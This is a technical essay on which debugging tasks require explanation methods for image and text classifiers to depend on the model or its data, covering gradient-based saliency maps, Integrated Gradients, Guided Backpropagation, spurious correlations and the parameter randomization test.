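# Debugging machine-learning models with explanations: which tasks require explanations to depend on the model and data

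## Models, training data and kinds of explanation

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model, and usually one input to that model, and returns something meant to show why the model behaves as it does. Developers use such methods to look for faults before they put a model to work. Researchers sometimes use them to learn from a trained model which features of the world go with which outcomes. An explanation has to meet different requirements for each purpose, and a small experiment with photographs of wolves shows how easy it is to confuse the two.

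Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The experimenters introduced this flaw deliberately to test whether people would notice it.

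The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student saw ten of the classifier's predictions, of which eight were correct and two were mistakes, on a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. At first, 10 of the 27 said they would trust the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduced. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input to mark the parts of the picture that counted most towards the answer. After seeing the explanations, 25 students named the snow and only 3 still trusted the classifier. The shift was large, but the sample was small and every student was looking at a classifier that really did rely on snow. The experiment didn't test how many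 would have blamed the snow after seeing explanations of a sound classifier.

The 12 students who named snow before seeing any explanation were right, with only the pictures and the answers to go on. What a model uses is a separate question from what goes with the label in its data. Snow went with the wolf label in all 20 training photographs, and anyone could have established that by looking through them, without the model. The evidence that the classifier relied on the snow was its behaviour on the other 60 pictures. A different classifier trained on the same 20 photographs might have used the animals' faces instead, even though there was snow behind every wolf. People confuse the two questions because they have the same answer in this case.

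A model may not rely on every pattern in its training data, as *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found for text. The study used MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent. To test whether models trained on MNLI rely on such cues, Ravuru and Srivastava edited the cues out while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and measured how far the model's probability for the label associated with the cue fell. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of ten cues. RoBERTa, a close relative trained on the same pairs, relied on six, and did not rely on cues for contradiction that BERT used. Other language models wrote and checked the edits, so some of the measured drops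 may come from changes in meaning that the checker missed. Still, studying MNLI alone could not have revealed a difference between the two models.

### Models and the data they learn from

A model, for present purposes, is a function. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a score for each possible class, such as "wolf" and "husky". The class with the highest score is the model's answer. In a neural network the function is a stack of simple steps, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write as

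$$f(x) = W^m \phi(W^{m-1} \phi(\ldots \phi(W^1 x + b^1) \ldots) + b^{m-1}) + b^m$$

Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights $W$, adds a list of numbers $b$, and (except at the last layer) applies a fixed function $\phi$. A common choice of $\phi$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

The architecture is the number, size, type and arrangement of the layers, along with the choice of $\phi$. The learned parameters are the numbers in $W$ and $b$. They normally start out random, and training adjusts them. A network with random parameters has its full architecture and will return scores for any photograph, even though it has learned nothing about wolves.

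Training requires a training set, a collection of inputs labeled with the answers the developer wants. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error between its scores and the labels. For the wolf classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues fed the output of an early layer of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, into a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. They used the 20 photographs to train only the regression's weights.

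This procedure doesn't specify what a wolf is. The model gets pictures and labels, and it can use any feature that helps predict the labels. A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Whether a connection is meaningful depends on the developer's goal. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives the example of sorting birds into waterbirds and landbirds by their bodily characteristics. Waterbirds do appear over water more often, so the background predicts the label outside the data too, but it is still spurious because the task is to sort birds by their bodies. If the task were to sort them by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature. Other spurious correlations exist only because of how somebody collected the data, as when all the waterbird pictures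 happen to carry one photographer's signature.

Statisticians use the term "spurious correlation" more strictly, to mean a correlation that is not causal, as *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains. The tide and the brightness of the night are correlated because both depend on the moon, but changing the tide would not change the brightness. Checking for causation in this sense requires an intervention in the world, which a developer with a fixed set of photographs cannot make, so the task-based sense is easier to apply for debugging.

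Steinmann's group uses a separate term, "shortcut", for when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The two terms correspond to the two questions above, because a spurious correlation is in the data and a shortcut is in the model.

### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution method takes a model and one input, and scores each feature of the input by its contribution to the output. For images, the features are usually pixels, and a heat map of their scores is called a saliency map. If a classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow in the image, a good saliency map would highlight the snow.

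A concept-based score takes a model, a class and a set of examples of some concept, and returns one number for how much the concept counts towards the class. The best-known version is TCAV, which Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV uses the examples to find a direction in the network's internal activity that stands for the concept. It then reports the share of the class's inputs whose class score would rise if their activity moved slightly in that direction. Somebody who suspected the wolf classifier could supply photographs of snow, and a TCAV score of 0.9 would mean that a nudge towards snow raises the "wolf" score for nine wolf pictures in ten. The user can choose the concept after training, but has to think of it first. (Sparse autoencoders, now common in work on language models, get round this by learning candidate concepts from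 the network's own activity.)

A training-example ranking orders a model's training examples by how much each affected one of the model's predictions. Influence functions are the standard way to estimate those effects without retraining the model many times. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines the idea with saliency maps to score individual pixels of a training image by their influence on the prediction for a chosen test image.

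### How attribution methods compute their scores

Most of the methods that matter here start from the gradient. Write $S(x)$ for the model's score for the class of interest. The gradient explanation is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the class score would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. For a linear model $S(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, the learned parameters.

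For anything more complicated, the gradient describes the function only near the input, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, even though only $x$ could have raised the output.

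Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the matching pixel:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. In a linear model this has a clear meaning, since $x_i w_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the total. It also brings the picture itself into the explanation. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a pixel with the value 0 can never show up on such a map. If 0 encodes black, a classifier that correctly finds a black ball on a white background will get a map on which the ball is blank. A sharp edge in the photograph can also produce a sharp edge in the map when the gradient has no edge there at all.

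Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat stretch by looking at the whole route to the input. The user picks a baseline $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of any signal, often an all-black image. The method then averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 E_{\text{grad}}\big((1 - t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x\big)\, dt$$

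Here $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores of all the features add up to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. Shapley values, another popular basis for attribution, share this property. For a linear model the formula gives $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$, which equals gradient times input when the baseline is zero. With a black baseline, black pixels again score zero.

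*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives half that value for the linear case. This looks like a slip, because the scores would then add up to only half the change in output, but it doesn't change which features rank highest.

SmoothGrad tackles a different nuisance. Raw gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient jumps about over distances too small for a person to see. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times over and average the resulting maps:

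$$E_{\text{sg}}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $E$ can be the plain gradient or any other attribution method. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values usually worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies brought little visible improvement. They judged this by eye because there was no agreed way to measure the quality of a map, and they acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect what the network does.

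Ordinary backpropagation computes a gradient by sending a signal backwards from the class score to the pixels, layer by layer, and stopping it at every ReLU that was off when the image went through. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), also stops the signal wherever it is negative. The resulting maps are clean and show fine detail, but they are not true gradients, and Wang and colleagues note that they cannot show which parts of an image counted against a class.

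GradCAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where the filter's pattern appears in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map in the last convolutional layer, and uses the average gradient over a map as that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, so that only regions that support the class remain. The resulting heat map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for some common networks. Guided GradCAM enlarges it to the size of the image and multiplies it by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

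### Measuring how alike two explanations are

An experimenter needs a numerical measure of how similar two saliency maps are to test whether an explanation changes when the model or the data change. Adebayo and colleagues used several such measures, two of which are most relevant here.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how similar two images look. It moves a small window over both images and compares the brightness, contrast and pattern inside the window. Identical images score 1, and images with nothing in common score about 0.

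Spearman rank correlation compares two maps by the order of their pixel scores rather than by how they look. It is 1 when the two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Experimenters compute it on either the raw scores or their absolute values, and this choice can change the result. If one map is a copy of the other with every sign reversed, the correlation on raw scores is −1, because every pixel that counted for the class now counts against it. On absolute values it is 1, because each pixel's score has the same size in both maps.

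When Adebayo's team compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with maps of random noise, both measures were within 0.001 of zero, which gives a direct reference point for the bottom of the scale. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports results from Krishna and colleagues that give a rough reference point higher up. Across six attribution methods and four tasks, the median Spearman correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A value of 0.5 is therefore more agreement than two methods typically reach on one prediction, and a value near 1 means that the maps are almost interchangeable.

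Intermediate SSIM values are harder to interpret. Unlike random noise, a gradient-times-input map contains the photograph as a factor, so two such maps of the same photograph can score well above zero even when their gradients are unrelated.

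## Why an explanation must change with the thing it is used to examine

Suppose a developer has two wolf classifiers, one that relies on snow and one that relies on the animals' faces, and an explanation method returns the same saliency map for both. The map may look sensible and even highlight the wolf, but the developer can't use it to tell which classifier is faulty. Adebayo and colleagues based their 2018 tests of saliency methods on this observation. Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave the explanation the same. The researchers argue that if an invariance conflicts with what a task requires, the user can safely reject the method for that task.

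### The invariance argument

A debugging task may require different judgements for two states of the model or the data. For example, one classifier should be judged "sound" and another "defective". If an explanation is the same in both states, it can't help anyone tell them apart.

This holds however skilled the developer is. Let $E(x; M)$ be the explanation of model $M$ for input $x$, and suppose the developer looks only at the explanation and flags the model as defective with probability $h(E)$. The function $h$ can be any rule at all, including a coin toss. If the sound model $M_0$ and the defective model $M_1$ get the same explanation, then

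$$P(\text{flag} \mid M_1) = h(E(x; M_1)) = h(E(x; M_0)) = P(\text{flag} \mid M_0) = p$$

If an explanation is the same whether or not the model is defective, a developer who relies on it alone will flag defective and sound models with the same probability $p$. A more suspicious developer has a higher $p$, and so catches more defects but also rejects more sound models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses this relationship to define random guessing: when a test ignores the model, its probability of passing a sound model is always one minus its probability of catching a defective one.

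A flag is also worthless as evidence. If the developer thought beforehand that the model was defective with probability $\pi$, then by Bayes' rule the probability after a flag is

$$P(M_1 \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1 - \pi) p} = \pi$$

Some explanation methods are random. SmoothGrad, for example, adds fresh noise on each run, so it almost never returns the same map twice. For these methods, the second premise has to be that both models produce each possible map with the same probability. If the probabilities are close but not equal, the developer can do slightly better than guessing. The detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the largest difference between the two models' probabilities of producing a map in any given set.

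Two maps with an SSIM of 0.95 may still differ in small ways that a program could detect but a person couldn't. Finding such similarity is therefore evidence against relying on visual inspection of the maps, but it doesn't prove that they contain no information about the model.

The argument applies only to judgements made from the explanation alone. In the wolf experiment, some students suspected that the model was using the snow before they saw any explanation. A useless map shown next to informative predictions can easily be credited with what people worked out from the predictions.

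The same reasoning applies to data. Adebayo and colleagues imagine training a model on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations do not change, they never explained anything about the relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

### The edge detector

An edge detector marks the places where a picture changes sharply. Its only input is the picture, so changing a model or its training data does not affect its output, which makes it useless for debugging a classifier. But Adebayo and colleagues compared edge maps of three photographs with saliency maps from a trained Inception network, and some were strikingly similar. The saliency maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the closest to the edge maps.

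An edge map can be mistaken for an explanation because it outlines the object in the image. Someone who sees the answer "bird" and a map with a bird's outline will tend to take the outline as the reason for the answer. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that edges naturally catch people's attention, so a map full of edges will match what they expect whether or not it reflects the model.

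Resemblance to an edge map doesn't prove that a method ignores the model, though, as a very small network shows. The network slides one 3-by-3 filter with weights $w_{kl}$ over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results to get a score $S$. Adebayo's team worked out its gradient for a pixel away from the border:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

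Here $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In an evenly coloured region the nearby ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same value. Near an edge the pattern of ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient. The map will therefore show edges even if the filter is random. Its values still depend on $w$, so the explanation does change with the parameters. The only way to find out whether the method depends on the model is to change the model and compute the map again, because a single map can't show this.

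### Sound, defective and random models

The parameter randomization test compares explanations of a trained model with explanations of a model whose parameters are partly or wholly random. Developers rarely need explanations to tell these models apart, because a fully random network is only as accurate as chance. Debugging usually means telling a sound trained model from a defective trained one, and the two may be equally accurate on ordinary test images.

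The test is still relevant because two trained models with the same architecture differ only in their parameters. If a method returned the same map for all parameter values, it would return the same map for the sound model and the defective one. But the experimenter has tried only a few random networks and has to generalize from them to all parameter values.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, explain how comparing a trained network's map with a random network's can mislead. Each picture in MNIST shows one handwritten digit on a blank background. A correct map for a trained classifier will highlight the digit, since there is nothing else in the picture. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit for the same reason, so the two maps can agree even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the model. The maps are then no use for telling the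 two networks apart on these pictures, but the same method might separate them on others. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should debug with a method that is independent of the model, but they object to concluding from such pictures that a method is independent. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, likewise warns against treating a sanity check as a verdict on a method for all tasks.

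Passing the randomization test is limited evidence that a method will help with debugging. Randomizing every parameter changes a model about as much as possible, and a method that responds to that change may not respond to the much smaller difference between a model that uses snow and one that uses faces. The test does reproduce one real bug, in which a coding error accidentally resets some of a trained model's weights to their random starting values. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) includes this bug in its classification.

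Taken literally, the demand that an explanation change with the parameters is also too strong. Doubling all the weights and the bias that lead into one ReLU and halving the weights that lead out of it changes the parameters, but the network returns the same output for every input, so there is nothing new to explain. Leavitt and Morcos want saliency methods to give identical results for functionally equivalent networks, defined as networks with identical outputs across a dataset. That is reasonable if the dataset contains every possible input, but too strict if it is limited. The snow classifier and the face classifier could agree on all 20 training photographs, and a developer would still want their explanations to differ. Debugging requires an explanation that changes when the model's behaviour changes in the respect the developer is asking about, including its behaviour on inputs outside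 the training set.

### Why dependence is not enough

An explanation method must depend on the model to be useful for debugging, but dependence alone is not enough. For example, a method could add up all the model's parameters, use the total to seed a random number generator, and draw a picture of random dots. Almost any change to the parameters would produce a different picture, but none of the pictures would explain anything.

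Serious methods can fail less obviously, by giving the same explanation for models that behave differently. Suppose Integrated Gradients is used to explain the output of a one-feature model at $x = 1$ with baseline 0. By completeness, the feature's score is $f(1) - f(0)$. Model A is $f(x) = x$, so its score is 1. Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.75, then falls with a slope of −2, reaching 1 at $x = 1$, so its score is also 1. If the feature were income and the output a bank's rating of a loan applicant, a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B. The plain gradient at $x = 1$ distinguishes the two models, since it is 1 for A and −2 for B.

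Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular way to compute Shapley values. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. For any two ways a model might respond to a feature near the input, a rich enough class of models contains two models that respond in these ways but get the same score for that feature. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough. Therefore, no rule that uses only the score can beat random guessing across all such models.

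"Across all such models" is a demanding standard because a rule must work even for the hardest model in the class. Trained networks might be easier cases, so the same paper tested ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data. No method clearly beat guessing on images, but that experiment treated single pixels as features, and few people debugging an image classifier need to know the effect of a single pixel.

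### How training data reach an explanation

Some tasks are about the training data, and methods differ in how much access they have to it. Training on a dataset $D$ produces parameters $\theta(D)$. The gradient uses only the input $x$ and the model, so its explanation has the form $E(x, \theta(D))$. The training data can affect such an explanation only through the learned parameters, so if such a method is invariant to the parameters, it must also be invariant to the training data. The reverse doesn't follow, because two training runs on the same data with different random starting values end with different parameters and may get different explanations.

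Other methods also use a background sample $B$ of inputs, which gives them the form $E(x, \theta(D), B)$. Expected Gradients replaces the single baseline of Integrated Gradients with an average over the training set. Observational Shapley values use correlations in the data to infer unknown features from known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) computes them for linear models from the mean and covariance of the inputs. With methods of this form, the explanation can change while the model stays fixed. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. The observational explanation still gave credit to body mass index because it is correlated with features the model used. A background sample usually consists of inputs without their labels, so the explanation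 can depend on which inputs go with which labels only through the parameters.

Training-example rankings have the form $E(x, \theta(D), D)$ because the method uses the labeled examples directly. Changing an example's label can therefore change that example's estimated influence even if nobody retrains the model.

"The data" is also ambiguous. It can mean the distribution of inputs (how common snowy photographs are), the pairing of inputs with labels (whether the snowy ones are labeled "wolf"), or single examples. Shuffling all the labels in a training set destroys the pairing but leaves the photographs unchanged, so it wouldn't affect an explanation that reflected only the distribution of inputs. Correcting one wrong label among thousands changes a single example but barely alters the overall pairing, which makes labeling errors hard to find through the learned parameters. In the experiments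 in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, attribution maps for mislabeled training images looked much like the maps from a model that had learned from the correct labels.

### What each task requires

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that users may want to know about a model, its training data, one test input or some combination of these. To find out what an explanation must depend on for a given task, a user can write down the two states that the explanation has to distinguish and see how they differ.

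| Task | States to separate | What the explanation must change with |
|---|---|---|
| Finding accidentally reset weights | Trained parameters; the same parameters with some reset at random | Learned parameters |
| Finding reliance on a spurious feature | Two trained models, of which only one uses the feature | Learned parameters |
| Advising a rejected applicant | Two models that respond differently to changes the applicant could make | Learned parameters |
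| Learning which features go with a label | Data with one pairing of inputs and labels; data with another | Pairing of inputs with labels |
| Finding mislabeled training examples | One example with the right label; the same example with a wrong one | Single examples and their labels |
| Finding outliers | An input that is typical of the data; one that is not | Distribution of inputs |
| Studying the architecture alone | Two architectures, both untrained | Architecture |
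| Locating an object in a picture | The object in one place; the object in another | The picture |

For the last two tasks, invariance to the learned parameters is not a defect. Adebayo and colleagues note that randomly initialized networks already respond to images in structured ways, and that an explanation that ignores both parameters and training data may still reflect the architecture. Someone studying the architecture would prefer an explanation that stayed much the same across random draws of parameters. An explanation used to locate an object needs to highlight the area the object occupies, which anyone can check against images marked by hand. An edge detector may be enough for a single object on a plain background, and Guided Backpropagation has served as one step in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images. However, a map that locates the object well isn't evidence that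 the classifier used the object.

Whether a photograph is an outlier depends on how it compares with the other photographs in the data, not on the labels. A method could therefore fail the label randomization test and still be good at finding outliers.

The rejected applicant who wants to know how to change the bank's decision is asking about the bank's model. Haufe and colleagues point out that a change that improves a model's output doesn't necessarily improve the outcome the model predicts, just as treating a symptom doesn't necessarily cure the disease. If the applicant wants to become better able to repay, the explanation has to reflect cause and effect in the world, and neither the model nor its training data is usually enough to establish that.

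### Spurious correlations and other hard cases

The table assigns reliance on a spurious feature to the learned parameters, but researchers disagree about what makes a feature spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute, without mentioning a model. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, calls a correlated feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of the class. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* argues that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intends.

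The wolf classifier's training photographs contained snow, the classifier relied on it, and people judged this to be a mistake. For debugging, an explanation has to reveal this reliance on snow. An explanation that reflected only how inputs are paired with labels would also point to snow for the sound classifier that uses the animals' faces, which would be a false alarm. The data are still useful, because a developer who knows that snow predicts the label will know what to look for.

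A person has to judge what an explanation shows. *The Pragmatic Frames* retells the case of a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model had learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient, whose position varied between hospitals. A map that highlighted the token would describe the model accurately, but someone who didn't know about the token might mistake the bright spot for a sign of disease.

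People who do know the task can disagree too. The same article reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and recorded each paper's reasons for calling a correlation undesirable; some gave several. The most common reason, in 126 papers, was that the correlation wouldn't hold on new data. In 104 it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 it was harmful, and in 53 a human wouldn't have used it. Only 12 papers relied on a causal definition. These standards can conflict. For example, the link between waterbirds and water holds on new photographs but is irrelevant to sorting birds by their bodies, so two developers could read the same accurate explanation and disagree about whether they had found a bug.

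*Spawrious* suggests a narrower standard, under which a spurious feature is harmful if it is enough to make the model predict the class when the object is absent. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can test for this without an explanation method by running the classifier on pictures of snow without animals.

A model can also use a feature that is unrelated to the label. Haufe and colleagues give an example with two features, where $X_1 = Y - X_2$ and $X_2$ is independent of the label $Y$. The best linear model is $X_1 + X_2$, which recovers $Y$ exactly by using $X_2$ to cancel the part of $X_1$ that is unrelated to $Y$. The model's gradient is $(1, 1)$, so $X_2$ scores as high as $X_1$ even though $X_2$ alone can't predict the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Age might be a suppressor in a medical model if a disease is related to blood pressure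 but not to age, and normal blood pressure rises with age.

The gradient in this example is entirely faithful to the model, but someone using it to learn which features are associated with the label would draw the wrong conclusion about $X_2$. The same problem arises in debugging. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex may have found discrimination, or a model that uses this feature to remove the effect of sex from the other features. To tell which, the regulator must know how sex, the other features and job performance vary together in the data, and an attribution computed from the model alone doesn't contain that information.

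## Testing dependence on the learned parameters

An experimenter can check whether an explanation method depends on a model's learned parameters by replacing the parameters with random numbers, explaining the same input again and comparing the two explanations. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this procedure, the parameter randomization test, in 2018. Many researchers have since used it to accept or reject saliency methods, and several have disputed what it measures. The critics mostly agree that a debugging method has to depend on the model, but they argue that a test result may come from the choice of layers, images or similarity measure rather than from the explanation method.

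### How the test works

In cascading randomization, the experimenter randomizes the parameters of the network's top layer, which produces the class scores, and computes the map. The experimenter then randomizes the next layer down as well, recomputes the map, and continues down to the bottom layer, which receives the pixels, until no learned parameters remain. In the other version, the experimenter randomizes one layer at a time and leaves all the others as trained. This helps show which layers a map depends on.

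Adebayo's team ran both versions. They randomized Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet's photographs in 1,000 classes, in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. They reset the weights and biases along with the variables that rescale activity between layers. They also trained two kinds of small network on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of small clothing pictures. One kind had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, and it classified 99.2 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly. The other had only fully connected layers and classified 98.7 per cent correctly. The team drew the new parameters from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

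The team compared maps by eye, by Spearman correlation on raw scores and on absolute values, by SSIM, and by a measure that correlates edge directions in two maps. They used the last two only for the ImageNet photographs because both are designed for natural images.

### The results from 2018

Gradient maps changed substantially as the team randomized the networks. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change in any of the networks, however many layers were random. The team also tried Guided Backpropagation on an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. They could hardly distinguish the trained network's map from the one a network with entirely random weights produced for the same X-ray. A doctor looking at the second map could not have known that its model had learned nothing about bones.

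The team judged that GradCAM passed because its maps changed too. But its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed near the top of the scale, as did those of the two methods that failed. GradCAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high even when the highlighted region moves, so whether GradCAM passes depends partly on which measure one trusts.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. For a photograph of a junco, both methods' maps still showed the bird's outline after the team had randomized several blocks. SSIM and the rank correlation on absolute values also remained high, but the rank correlation on raw scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

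### Why Integrated Gradients keeps its look

Both methods multiply something computed from the model by the image. For a linear model with weights $w$, Integrated Gradients returns $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$, where $x$ is the image and $\bar{x}$ is the baseline. Replacing $w$ with random weights $w'$ changes this to $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w'$. Both maps share the factor $(x - \bar{x})$, which is the image when the baseline is black.

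Suppose the baseline is black and someone displays only the size of each score, as grey-scale saliency maps usually do. Taking logarithms leaves the order of the pixels unchanged and splits each score into two parts:

$$\log |x_i w_i| = \log |x_i| + \log |w_i|$$

The first part is the same for both models. Let $V_x$ be the variance of $\log |x_i|$ across the pixels and $V_w$ the variance of $\log |w_i|$. If the two sets of weights are unrelated to each other and to the picture, and vary equally, the correlation between the two sets of logarithms is

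$$\frac{V_x}{V_x + V_w}$$

This is always above zero for a picture with any contrast, and it approaches 1 when the picture varies much more than the weights. But the sign of each score depends only on the weight, because pixel values are never negative. Random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so the signed scores of the two models are unrelated.

Black pixels make the similarity on absolute values even higher. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop paper, had reported that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones, both to the eye and by rank correlation. Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients objected. As Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, point out, nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are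 black, and with a black baseline all of them score exactly zero whatever the network. If a share $p$ of the pixels scores zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the Spearman correlation works out at

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1 - p)^2}$$

With $p = 0.8$ this is 0.98, so two networks with nothing in common would appear to get almost identical explanations.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST pictures. When they left out the black pixels but kept absolute values, the correlation dropped sharply once they randomized the output layer, then levelled off at around 0.4. They got nearly the same figure, 0.424, by multiplying digits by pairs of random vectors, so the shared picture is enough to explain the remaining correlation. When they kept the signs, the correlation went to zero even with the black pixels included. In coloured maps of the digit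 8, randomizing the network flipped parts of the strokes from positive to negative.

The longer 2018 paper addressed this objection by reporting the correlation both with and without the signs of the scores, and the two sides now largely agree on the numbers. Integrated Gradients depends on the parameters, but a map that hides the signs can also hide this dependence. A developer who uses the method for debugging should therefore look at maps that show positive and negative scores in different colours. Sundararajan and Taly claimed only to have answered the case against the method, not to have shown that it is trustworthy, and they wanted more work on how people read such maps.

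### Why Guided Backpropagation barely responds to the upper layers

Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the picture, so it needs a different explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that the method approximately reconstructs the picture from the network's filters.

Their simplest case is a random network with one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a layer that adds up the results to get class scores. Consider one patch $y$ of the picture. Filter $w_i$ switches its ReLU on if $w_i \cdot y > 0$, and the weight $V_{ik}$ connects it to the score for class $k$. Guided Backpropagation drops negative signals, so apart from a scaling factor the patch gets the explanation

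$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_{ik}, 0)\; w_i\; \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

The filters point in random directions, but the ones that switch on all lie on the same side as the patch. Averaging them cancels everything except the direction of the patch itself. If all the weights are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $c$, then for large $N$ the sum approaches

$$\frac{c^2}{2\pi} \cdot \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

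The expression no longer depends on the class $k$, because the average of $\max(V_{ik}, 0)$ is the same for every class. Reassembling the patches therefore gives something close to the original picture, whichever class the user asks about. The plain gradient uses $V_{ik}$ instead of $\max(V_{ik}, 0)$, so positive and negative weights cancel and leave noise that depends on the particular weights.

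The averaging works best with small filters, because fewer of them are needed. For filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters gave a recognizable Guided Backpropagation map of a tabby cat. A random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave only noise, because each unit takes the whole image as input.

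Training changes the filters, so this proof doesn't cover trained networks directly. Trained filters tend to respond to edges and other particular patterns, and patches without them disappear from the map. Nie's group therefore say that the maps of a trained network partly recover the picture. They tested VGG-16, a convolutional network with three fully connected layers at the top. When they kept the trained weights as far as the last group of convolutional layers and randomized the layers above, the map of the cat stayed almost the same. The map became blurry when they randomized only the first convolutional layer.

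The finding that Guided Backpropagation shows no change needs qualification. In VGG-16, the method reproduced every fine detail of the picture when the network was fully random, but only some of them when it was trained. The method does respond to the filters near the bottom, but barely to the upper layers, which combine the filters' outputs into class scores.

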